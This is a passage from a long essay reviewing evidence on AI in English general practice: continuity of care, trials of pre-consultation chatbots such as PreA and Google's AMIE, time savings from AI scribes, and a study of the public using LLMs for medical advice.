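Triska writes that nobody decided to get rid of continuity. Repeated campaigns encouraged people to see their GP, demand grew, and practices coped by making each contact smaller and giving it to whoever was free. He helped to build such systems and says he would probably do it again, because otherwise people couldn't get through at all. Kajaria-Montag's results suggest that this approach is partly self-defeating, because patients who see someone they don't know come back sooner, which adds to demand.

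Supporters of AI can fairly reply that they didn't cause these problems. Colin already sees whoever is free, so the useful comparison is between a stranger with AI and one without it, and refusing the software would not bring his old GP back. This is a good argument against keeping AI out of general practice, but a weaker reply to Salisbury, who wants money for doctors and stable practices. It also does not rule out that AI will make the loss harder to reverse.

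Other countries show that the decline isn't inevitable. Sandvik and colleagues cite studies in which patients had 78% of their contacts with the doctor they saw most in Norway, 61% in England and 33% in Sweden. The average Norwegian GP has 1,113 patients, less than half the English number per full-time GP, though many Norwegian GPs also spend a day or two a week on other public duties. Staffing is only part of the explanation, since Norwegians also choose a named GP who is responsible for them. English practices must assign every patient a named doctor too, but according to Kajaria-Montag and colleagues some treat this as an administrative formality. Sweden had the longest consultations in Irving's review, so a country can apparently have long consultations without much continuity.

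### Whether patients want it

Salisbury's case would be weaker if patients didn't much care who they saw. *What do patients and clinicians think about continuity in general practice* (Burch, Skyrme and Checkland, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 health professionals in England and six focus groups with 40 patients, held between July 2024 and February 2025. Many of the patients had no real experience of continuity and struggled to see its value. Both patients and clinicians often put other things first, such as being seen quickly, and doubted that practices could restore continuity under present conditions.

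Forty people in focus groups can't show how common these views are, and the views can be read in two ways. Patients may know what they want and be happy with a prompt answer from a competent stranger, or they may not miss continuity because they have never had it. Burch and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They warn of a "tipping point" after which so many patients will see general practice purely as a way to reach medical services that continuity will be impossible to revive. Triska suspects that many patients would care more about not having to repeat their whole story than about speed.

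The evidence on trust is also mixed. Khan cites a study of more than 6,000 English practices in which patients had more confidence in their clinicians where continuity was higher and more appointments were face to face and with GPs. Yet in the 2025 national survey, after years of falling continuity, over 90% of patients had confidence in the professional they last saw. Khan attributes this to patients trusting general practice as an institution in place of a particular doctor. She also cites Norwegian research in which older people trusted online consultations only if they already had a relationship with their GP. If the same is true of AI, it may work best for patients who already have continuity of care, even though it is supposed to replace that continuity.

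The familiar person need not always be a doctor. A nurse who has treated Colin for years may well know him better than the next available GP. Odebiyi, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of relational continuity in England*, analysed 696 questionnaires from patients at 19 practices. Patients reported the most continuity with a GP they preferred, followed by nurses and other staff, and the least with other GPs. The result is tentative because only 23% of those invited replied.

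There is also no proven way to restore continuity. Fox, Dickson and colleagues (2024), in *Delivering relational continuity of care in UK general practice*, found 17 attempts. Some practices gave each doctor a personal list of patients, some changed how they booked appointments, and others sent urgent cases to separate hubs so that GPs could follow up the rest. Most of the evidence came from case studies, which measured continuity so differently that the reviewers couldn't say which approach worked best. Ten of the 17 attempts already used digital technology, including online consultations and reminders.

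## Whether AI frees time, and what more time would bring

People who hope that AI can make up for short consultations assume that it saves doctors time and that patients do better when doctors spend more time with them. Researchers have tested whether it saves time in randomised trials, but they know much less about how a few extra minutes affect patients.

### A chatbot before the specialist

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, report one of the clearest time savings. In early 2025 they tested a chatbot called PreA with patients seeing specialists, not GPs, at two teaching hospitals in western China. Patients in China often go straight to a hospital, so the specialist may know nothing about them when the visit starts. PreA does some of what a primary care doctor would have done beforehand. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small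 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

Before the visit, patients answered PreA's questions on a phone, by voice or text, in about nine exchanges. The software then wrote a report covering their history, including family history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, which was meant to stop doctors from pasting it into their notes.

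The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, use it with help from a member of staff, or see the doctor as usual, and they analysed the results for 2,069. About a fifth of these were relatives or carers answering for a patient. The participants saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. If a patient hadn't used the chatbot, the specialist's report gave only age and sex.

Visits averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, a difference of 1.27 minutes, or 28.7%. With PreA and a helper they averaged 3.17 minutes, so the helper made no real difference. Visits were shorter with PreA at both hospitals and at every level of age, income and education. However, the researchers enrolled only people who could communicate by phone, and they excluded anyone with a psychological disorder.

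The 28.7% has a 95% confidence interval of 22.7% to 34.8%. This range allows for chance, since another 2,069 people would have had different problems and given a slightly different average. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. An interval's width depends on the number of visits and how much they vary.

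We can reconstruct the 95% confidence interval for the time saved. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual visits spread around their average, was 2.25 minutes with PreA and 2.77 without. With 691 people in one group and 689 in the other, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance is likely to shift it) is √(2.25²/691 + 2.77²/689), or about 0.14 minutes. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the 1.27-minute saving gives a range of 1.00 to 1.54 minutes, which matches the published percentages almost exactly. The whole range is above zero, so the saving is statistically significant, meaning that chance is a poor explanation for it. But the interval doesn't account for bias or show what would happen in an English GP's surgery.

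### What the stopwatch left out

In the Chinese trial, timing began when the patient and doctor started talking, so it excluded the time specialists spent reading reports. They spent about 15 seconds on a PreA report and four on a report with only age and sex. Including this reading time reduces the saving to about 1.1 minutes.

It also left out the patient's own time. People who used PreA alone spent 3.51 minutes with it, so the chatbot and doctor together took 6.65 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who only saw the doctor. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) describes the saving as partly a transfer of effort to patients. Most patients probably lost little, because people at these clinics waited over half an hour anyway. The effort is greater for people who find a phone hard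 to use, and Basu worries that poorer patients might end up dealing mainly with an algorithm while richer ones keep their time with a doctor.

Patients and doctors also liked the system, but their ratings are weaker evidence than the timings. On a five-point scale, patients who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99, against 3.44 for those who didn't use it. Doctors rated the full report's help in coordinating care at 3.69, against 1.73 for a report with only age and sex. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and doctors could tell which report they had. Basu also points out that almost any structured report would look useful next to one with only age and sex. Still, patients with the shorter visits rated their doctors as more attentive, so there is no sign that they felt rushed.

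Tao and colleagues did not measure whether patients got better care, since they did not check the doctors' diagnoses against a reliable standard, count return visits or look for harm. They trained a program to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of other patients, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. But when they compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes, the relevant part of the notes was blank in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, so the notes might well not show what a doctor missed in a three-minute visit.

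Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, registered a Chinese trial that does measure diagnostic accuracy, again with specialists. It has only about 50 visits in each of three groups. If those visits vary in length as much as the ones Tao and colleagues timed, the confidence interval for any time saving will extend about a minute either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily miss an effect as large as PreA's.

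I would expect a similar chatbot to save an English GP a smaller share of the visit.

GPs already have the patient's record on the screen, whereas the Chinese specialists who saved time would otherwise have started with only the patient's age and sex. GPs may also spend more of their nine minutes examining the patient, explaining and agreeing a plan, which a chatbot's summary doesn't shorten.

### Thirty-two minutes

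Saving 1.27 minutes on each of 25 patients frees about 32 minutes. The doctor could spend that time on the same patients, so that each visit lasted 4.41 minutes again but began with the history already taken. Or she could see ten more patients at 3.14 minutes each. The extra reading reduces the saving to about 27 minutes, enough for eight more patients.

Tao and colleagues also compared doctors in the trial with similar doctors at the hospitals who weren't taking part. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15% more than the 24.8 seen by the others (confidence interval 3% to 27%). Their patients waited about as long as the other doctors' patients.

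Doctors were not randomly assigned to take part, so those who did may already have been quicker. The researchers matched them on specialty, shift and seniority, but not on speed. Even so, the difference is about the size we would expect from the chatbot. At most two-thirds of these doctors' patients had used the PreA chatbot. That would free about 21 minutes for every 25 patients, enough to see six more at most. The doctors saw nearly four more. If the chatbot was the reason, they used much of the saved time to see more patients rather than to spend longer with each one.

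### What scribes save

AI scribes have had more testing, mostly in the United States. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, doctors given one scribe, Nabla, cut their time on each note by 9.5% relative to doctors without a scribe (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors given the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, saved 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

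The better result is a modest time saving. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the doctors using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds. But the doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds of the drop is attributable to the scribe. A before-and-after comparison of the Nabla doctors alone would have attributed all 41 seconds to it.

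However, doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds in each, not far from the 90 seconds the British government hopes for. The scribe might save less in other visits, because doctors may have used it where it helped most. By the government's figures, English GPs spend up to 84 seconds of a ten-minute slot entering data. These American doctors were spending over three times as long on a note, so they also had more time to save.

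*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested an AI scribe with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's clinics, 54 of them in family medicine, internal medicine or paediatrics. The clinicians were randomly assigned to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day.

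Whether it also got people home earlier is doubtful. A summary of the trial, Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), reports a 30-minute cut in after-hours work. But converting the computer logs to a standard working day had produced some extremely high values. When Afshar and Baumann left out the top 3% of observations, the estimated cut fell to about 11 minutes, with a confidence interval from 0 to 23 minutes. The time saved on notes remained after a similar correction.

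The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, wasn't randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 got a scribe. At four of the five, clinicians chose whether to have one. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's working time with the change among colleagues who didn't have a scribe at that point. This removes fixed differences between the two groups, but the comparison could still be biased if, for example, clinicians signed up just when they had decided to catch up on their paperwork.

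For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent 16 minutes less on notes and 13 minutes less in the electronic record as a whole. Those in primary care spent 27 minutes less on notes. After-hours work didn't change significantly. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results.

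Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week (interval 0.17 to 0.81). They had been seeing only about 28 a week, because many academic doctors spend much of their time on other work. The 16 minutes saved on notes in every eight hours is 3.3% of that time, and 3.3% of 28 visits is 0.94. So, very roughly, half of the time saved went into seeing more patients. We can't tell from the study whether their existing patients got any of the rest.

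### Less tired without much more time

AI scribes seem to improve doctors' morale more than they save time. In Wisconsin, burnout scores fell by 20%, and the share of clinicians reporting high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. In Los Angeles, burnout scores were about 7% better with either scribe, including the one that saved no measurable time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* quotes Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, who thinks the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout found in earlier research.

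One plausible explanation is that a doctor who doesn't have to remember everything for the note has less on her mind, even if she finishes at the same time. Another is that people feel better about work for a while after getting something they wanted. All these clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and they reported their own feelings. However, the Wisconsin improvement lasted through the trial's 24 weeks, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

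The most striking burnout figures come from weaker studies. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout among 263 American clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but it had no comparison group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled the research, reaches much more cautious conclusions. The range of effects on burnout it would expect in a new setting includes no benefit, and its interval for time spent on notes includes both a large saving and a moderate increase.

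Checking the draft uses up some of the time saved, and doctors can't safely skip it. The doctors in Los Angeles reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident.

### Dutch GPs under observation

van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, studied the setting that matters most here. An observer sat in on 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs and GP trainees and timed each task as it happened, which is more reliable than working out times from computer logs. The researchers had registered the study in advance. Each GP was observed for about two days without a scribe and, after a couple of weeks' practice, for about two days with one, a Dutch product called Juvoly QuickConsult.

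The scribe saved 42.7 seconds of note-writing per consultation (interval 31 to 56 seconds), about half the time an English GP spends on data entry in a ten-minute slot. Over a session of 18 patients, this would save 13 minutes, less than half of the 27 minutes implied by the government's figure of 90 seconds per consultation.

Consultations as a whole didn't get significantly shorter. The best estimate was a drop of 61 seconds, with an interval from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer. The estimated saving shrank when the researchers adjusted for the patients' complaints. This is weak evidence of a saving, but it doesn't rule one out. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that note-writing fell by 69% in simulated primary care visits, but the visits still weren't significantly shorter.

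The interviews suggest why GPs can spend less time writing notes without the visit getting shorter. Several GPs used to type while the patient undressed for an examination, and with the scribe they just waited. One used the time he gained to deal with more complaints in the same visit, as advocates hope, and others used it for practice work. Patients' ratings of their consultations didn't change. Most said the GP had already given them enough time and attention, though nine in ten of these appointments had 15-minute slots, compared with the usual 10 minutes in England.

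The notes were longer in most sections but, worryingly, recorded about 20% fewer examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature. The scribe can only record what is said aloud, and doctors often don't voice what they see and feel when examining a patient. They were supposed to add these findings by hand but often didn't add enough. One GP also said he was less inclined to make small talk because it made the summaries worse. Better summaries would not be worth less small talk if continuity matters as much as Salisbury and Triska think, because small talk is one way a doctor gets to know a patient.

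This was a before-and-after study, so something other than the scribe may have changed between the two periods. The Los Angeles doctors without a scribe also got faster. The 12 GPs were keen to try the software, so they aren't typical. But the Dutch result is close enough to the American ones that a saving of well under a minute per consultation is a sensible guess for general practice, at least with the scribes of 2025.

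### Do longer consultations help?

Even if doctors gave patients all the time that AI saved, patients might not notice. For *Investigating the relationship between consultation length and patient experience*, Elmore, Burt and colleagues (2016) filmed 440 consultations with 45 GPs in England and asked the patients to rate each one straight afterwards. The consultations averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds and ranged from just over two minutes to more than half an hour.

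Consultation length had almost no link with the ratings. Each extra minute was associated with a rise of 0.02 points on a 100-point communication scale (interval −0.20 to 0.25). Even at the top of that interval, five more minutes would correspond to a rise of only 1.25 points. Length also showed no link with trust in the doctor, overall satisfaction, or patients' answers when asked whether the doctor had given them enough time.

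There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. About 63% of patients gave communication the highest possible score, which left little room for longer visits to improve the scores, even though the researchers had chosen practices with low scores in the national survey. Doctors also spend longer on harder problems. If a patient with a frightening diagnosis gets 20 minutes and one with an ear infection gets five, equal ratings might mean that the extra time did a lot of good. Patients who saw the doctor they preferred rated communication higher, which supports continuity more than it supports longer appointments.

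Elmore and colleagues add that patients' experience is only part of good care, and that safe and effective treatment may need more time. They cite studies linking longer consultations to better blood pressure control, fewer prescriptions and better recognition of long-term and psychological problems. In these studies, though, the doctors who took longer may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

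Trials that deliberately change the length of consultations avoid that problem. Elmore and colleagues summarise a review of these trials by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Doctors with more time did not prescribe more, order more tests or refer more patients, and patients were no more satisfied. But the doctors did spend more time discussing how to stay healthy, and they may have measured blood pressure more often. The trials were few and not of high quality, and a 2016 update did not change the review's conclusions.

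The part about prevention is the encouraging one for Colin, because a doctor would most likely ask about his father when discussing how to stay healthy, and a cholesterol test is a routine check like a blood pressure reading. This doesn't show that longer visits would have caught his case, but it makes that a reasonable bet. Forty-three seconds is enough time to ask about heart disease in the family, but not to deal with the answer if a second problem takes about two minutes.

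The argument for longer visits is probably strongest for people with several long-term conditions, who may need the doctor to weigh one treatment against another. Elmore and colleagues say these patients may need more time and call for research on whether it helps them. At two minutes for each additional problem, someone with four problems needs six minutes more than someone with one, and no scribe saves that much in a single visit. But a practice could pool the time saved across visits. If the Dutch saving of 43 seconds per consultation held up in England and shortened consultations, the 13 minutes saved in a session of 18 patients would give two of them an extra six minutes each.

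## Whether a chatbot can take the history

If software could take Colin's history before he arrived, the practice would not have to find extra minutes for it. In China, the PreA chatbot did this and shortened hospital visits, but the trial didn't establish whether the histories were complete or the suggested diagnoses correct. Two other studies come closer to testing this, and at first sight their results conflict. In Boston, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a doctor and usually included the right diagnosis in its list of possible ones. In an experiment run from Oxford, people who consulted a chatbot were worse at naming a likely condition than people who looked for information in their own way.

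### From questionnaires to conversations

Warner Slack's computer of 1966 was an early attempt at automatic history taking, but the idea is older. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Cornell Medical Index of 1949, a questionnaire that picked up relevant facts doctors had missed. Later programs, such as INTERNIST-I in the 1970s, concentrated on diagnosis. Two of them, DXplain and Isabel, did about as well as a consensus of experts but made little difference to patient care. Shortly before LLMs arrived, Babylon Health offered a symptom checker that questioned patients directly, and evaluators found its accuracy varied.

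An LLM is much better than these systems at understanding an answer in the patient's own words and following it up. If Colin writes that his knee "goes funny on the stairs", the LLM can ask whether he means that it gives way.

### How AMIE chooses a question

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system. For the Boston study it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM with no extra medical training. Google's engineers turned the model into an interviewer by instructing it to take each conversation through five phases.

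During intake, AMIE introduces itself and asks for basic details and the main complaint, so Colin would type that his knee hurts. It then takes a history of the symptoms and anything relevant to them. Next, in diagnostic validation, it asks questions to help confirm or rule out the diagnoses it is considering, summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. It gives an assessment only after this, listing possible diagnoses and, in some cases, next steps to discuss with the doctor. In the wrap-up the patient can ask questions, and AMIE sometimes revises its assessment in response.

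AMIE keeps notes that the patient doesn't see. They contain a summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, a list of important missing facts and a draft plan. AMIE updates the notes as the patient answers and, much as a good doctor does, uses the possible diagnoses and missing facts to choose its next question. Suppose the notes on Colin list torn cartilage, arthritis and gout. AMIE might ask whether his knee locks, because locking points towards torn cartilage. If he says it does, torn cartilage moves up the list, and AMIE might next ask whether he twisted the knee.

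This makes an interview about a knee efficient, but it gives AMIE little reason to ask about Colin's father, whose heart attack doesn't help distinguish torn cartilage from arthritis. The doctors who graded the Boston conversations thought AMIE covered family history well in 48 of 98 cases. In another 43, they found it acceptable that AMIE left the subject out, and they would probably judge a sore knee the same way. They would be right about the knee, but Colin would still not get his cholesterol test.

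A standard questionnaire that asks every patient about family heart disease would do better here than a skilled interviewer. A developer could easily add that question to AMIE's intake, and PreA's reports did cover family history. But someone has to decide that the chatbot should also ask about problems the patient didn't come in for, and which of the many possible questions are worth everyone's time.

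### A hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE between April and November 2025 at a large teaching practice in Boston with about 40,000 patients. The patients in the study had booked prompt appointments for a new, non-emergency problem. They typed answers to AMIE's questions on a computer at home up to five days beforehand. Their doctor then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

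A second doctor watched every chat live on a shared screen. This doctor had to stop the chat if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, if the AI was causing serious distress, if its advice might do clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Halfway through the study, replies had become so slow that the researchers switched to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore come from two versions of AMIE.

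The patients were a fairly easy group to interview. They had to be adults already registered with the practice, with English as their main language, an online account and a single complaint. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant and anyone with a mental health complaint, and staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision arrangements didn't work with a phone. Half of the patients in the study were under 50, whereas more than half of the practice's urgent appointments in that period were for people over 60.

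Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 then saw the doctor. Of the 14 who didn't finish, 12 were lost to technical problems or departures from the study's rules. The other two turned out during the chat to have a problem the study excluded.

The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, which is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 100. The NHS App's triage tool is meant to reach 200,000 patients in its first year, and 3% of them would be 6,000 people.

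The March 2026 version of the paper lists three cases in which supervising doctors stepped in with comments. One asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. The count was higher when the study appeared in The Lancet, which Schaekermann announced on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

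The study can't show whether AMIE saved time. The researchers asked patients whether the visit had felt more efficient than it would have been without AI, but they published no timings. Every patient used AMIE, so there were no ordinary visits for comparison. A doctor also watched each chat from beginning to end, which almost certainly took more medical time than AMIE could have saved.

### How good the diagnoses were

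Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's record and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or a very close one, first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and anywhere on its list in 90%. With only 98 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 83% for the top three and from about 84% to 96% for the whole list.

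Reaching 90% took lists of up to seven conditions. A long list can remind a doctor of something she hadn't considered, but it also gives her more to read and perhaps more to investigate.

The final diagnosis was uncertain in many cases. A test such as a scan or blood test had confirmed it in 46 patients, but in the other 52 it rested on a doctor's judgement. Often this was the doctor who had first seen the patient, and who may have read AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced that doctor's diagnosis, AMIE's measured accuracy would be inflated. AMIE scored somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and its accuracy was still high in the confirmed cases.

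Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors who saw the patients, without being told which were which. They rated the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 of 98 cases. For the plans, they preferred the doctor's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and had no preference in the other 47. But they gave the doctors' plans top marks for practicality in 91 cases, against 73 for AMIE's, and top marks for value for money in 86, against 66.

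*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) attributes this to the information each side had. AMIE could not examine the patient or read the record, so it had to keep more possibilities open, which meant more tests. The doctors could do both, knew what their own clinic could easily arrange, and had AMIE's transcript. The study therefore compared a doctor who had AMIE's history with AMIE alone. A practice would want to know how that doctor compares with herself on an ordinary day without AMIE.

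Asking more questions did not always improve AMIE's diagnoses, which weakens the argument that a chatbot can do better simply because it has no ten-minute limit. The researchers used another Gemini model to score AMIE's working notes as they changed during each conversation. When AMIE ended with the right diagnosis in first place, its list had usually been good from the start and improved as it asked more questions. In the other conversations, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups.

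Part of that pattern arises because the researchers sorted the conversations by how they ended. Still, an interviewer that starts with the wrong idea may become more confident in it. Doctors do this too, and call it premature closure. Colin's doctor couldn't safely use AMIE's confidence to decide whether to ask the questions again herself.

### When the patient has to lead

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested something closer to what people do at home. In autumn 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two medical scenarios to act out, such as a 20-year-old student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought possible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written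 the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

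People with an LLM chose what to do about as well as those without one, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high without an LLM (interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that people without one did so in a little under half of cases. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

The models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, so the problem lay in their conversations with people. The transcripts show roughly where it arose. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases while talking to people, a drop of about 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost between the models' suggestions and people's final answers.

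The first loss arose partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some people got narrow answers because they had asked about something specific, such as whether the problem could be due to stress.

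The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second and larger loss came from people's difficulty choosing between suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. People's final answers were only slightly better, at 38.7%, so they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad.

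The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to follow a script. Someone with a real headache would have a stronger reason to concentrate, but might also be frightened and wouldn't have the symptoms written out in front of them. All three models are also old now, and newer ones have more medical knowledge and ask better questions. Bean and colleagues weren't sure whether better models would do better with real users. The 2024 models already had nearly all the knowledge these scenarios required, so any improvement would have to come mainly from how models communicate with people.

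### Whether it helps if the software leads

Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and that a chatbot for patients will need similar skills. AMIE's five phases are meant to supply them. It asks Colin about locking, so he doesn't have to know that locking is important, and it reads its summary back to him, which gives him a chance to notice what he forgot.

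AMIE was right in 90% of cases, compared with 69% of the Oxford conversations, but it offered many more suggestions. If we count only the first two conditions on its list, about as many as the Oxford models mentioned, AMIE was also right in 69% of cases. The comparison therefore doesn't show that leading the interview solves most of the first problem.

Even that comparison is rough. AMIE's task was harder because it had to find one final diagnosis, while the Oxford researchers accepted any condition on a list. But AMIE used a newer model, and its patients knew that a doctor was watching. Neither study tested the same model in both roles. A fair test would randomly assign people with the same problem to a chatbot that leads the interview or to one that only answers questions, and nothing in either study would make such a trial difficult.

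The second loss has a simpler remedy, which is to send the list to a clinician. A doctor should be much better than Colin at telling a good suggestion from a bad one. In Boston, though, the doctors returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read what AMIE sent. That leaves 44 visits, less than half, in which we know the doctor read it. The researchers blame the delay in emailing transcripts, which they had to do because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records. A connected system should do better.

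Handing over to a clinician also doesn't help if the patient never sees one. If My NHS GP, the British government's planned tool, tells Colin to look after his knee himself, he has to decide alone whether to believe it, like the Oxford participants.

Testing chatbots on simulated patients won't reveal these problems reliably. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate among human participants. The simulated patients also found different scenarios difficult than real people did. Google had refined AMIE partly through conversations with simulated patients, and earlier studies had tested it on actors, so the Boston study is valuable simply for using people with real complaints.

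### What patients and doctors thought of it

Patients in Boston mostly liked AMIE. In interviews with 20 of them, many described it as empathetic and easy to understand, and some felt less pressure than they often did with a clinician. They liked organising their thoughts before a short appointment. Attitudes to AI in general improved after the chat and were still better after the visit to the doctor.

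Trust was weaker. Fewer than half of the patients thought the chatbot, AMIE, would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. The actors who played patients in Google's earlier studies had been more trusting, perhaps because they weren't sharing their own private information. Most patients still said they would happily use AMIE again.

Brodeur and colleagues cite other interviews in which some patients trusted a chatbot more because it was convenient and they didn't feel judged, especially people from groups with reason to distrust the health service. That fits Blease's claim that patients may tell a machine more. The Boston study is a poor test of that claim because the patients knew a doctor was reading along, and it excluded mental health, one of the subjects where embarrassment matters most.

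The doctors who had read AMIE's material found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, and in 25 they thought it might have changed what they did. Ten of them gave interviews, in which they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, meaning that the summaries had more detail than they usually got. They said they could spend the visit checking the patient's history instead of collecting it, and had more time for advice. Some disliked having to prepare twice for the same patient when the transcript arrived at an awkward moment.

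Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that the study couldn't show how safe the approach would be without close supervision. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

### What a typed interview leaves out

A patient can report pain, but a doctor has to find out whether the joint is warm or contains fluid, and how far it bends. The examination also changes the history. If Colin winces when the doctor presses the inner side of his knee, she may ask about an injury he had forgotten. AMIE asks its questions days before the examination, so it cannot follow up on what the doctor finds.

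AMIE also lacked the information in patients' voices and faces. A doctor may notice that someone is breathless at the end of a sentence, or says "fine" in a tone that suggests otherwise. Brodeur and colleagues expect later systems to use sound and video, which could recover some of this information. They also suggest that an AI scribe could pass on the examination findings that the doctor says aloud, but doctors often don't say them, as the Dutch GPs showed.

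Without access to the record, AMIE had only what patients remembered and thought to mention, so it couldn't have detected that Colin had never had a cholesterol test. Connecting it to the record would make that gap visible, but the record has no entry about his father, and only Colin or a relative can supply that information. Google has also tested AMIE across several visits, but only with actors.

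Typing is difficult for some patients. The supervising doctors noticed that older people often needed long sessions, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long lists of medicines and complicated histories. Several patients needed help to get started. The study required a computer, which probably excluded many people like them.

The hardest thing to learn from a patient is a worry they haven't mentioned. Tzortziou Brown points out that GPs build up knowledge of a patient over time, which is the source of the hunches Triska describes. A chatbot taking Colin's history for the first time wouldn't have that knowledge, but neither would a locum.

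The Boston study offers a small sign that a chatbot can sometimes bring out these worries. Two patients had booked for one reason but revealed during the chat, with a doctor watching, that they really wanted to talk about something else. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study excluded both subjects, so the researchers had to remove these patients, and we don't learn how well AMIE would have handled what they told it.

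## Whether AI advice reduces errors and harm

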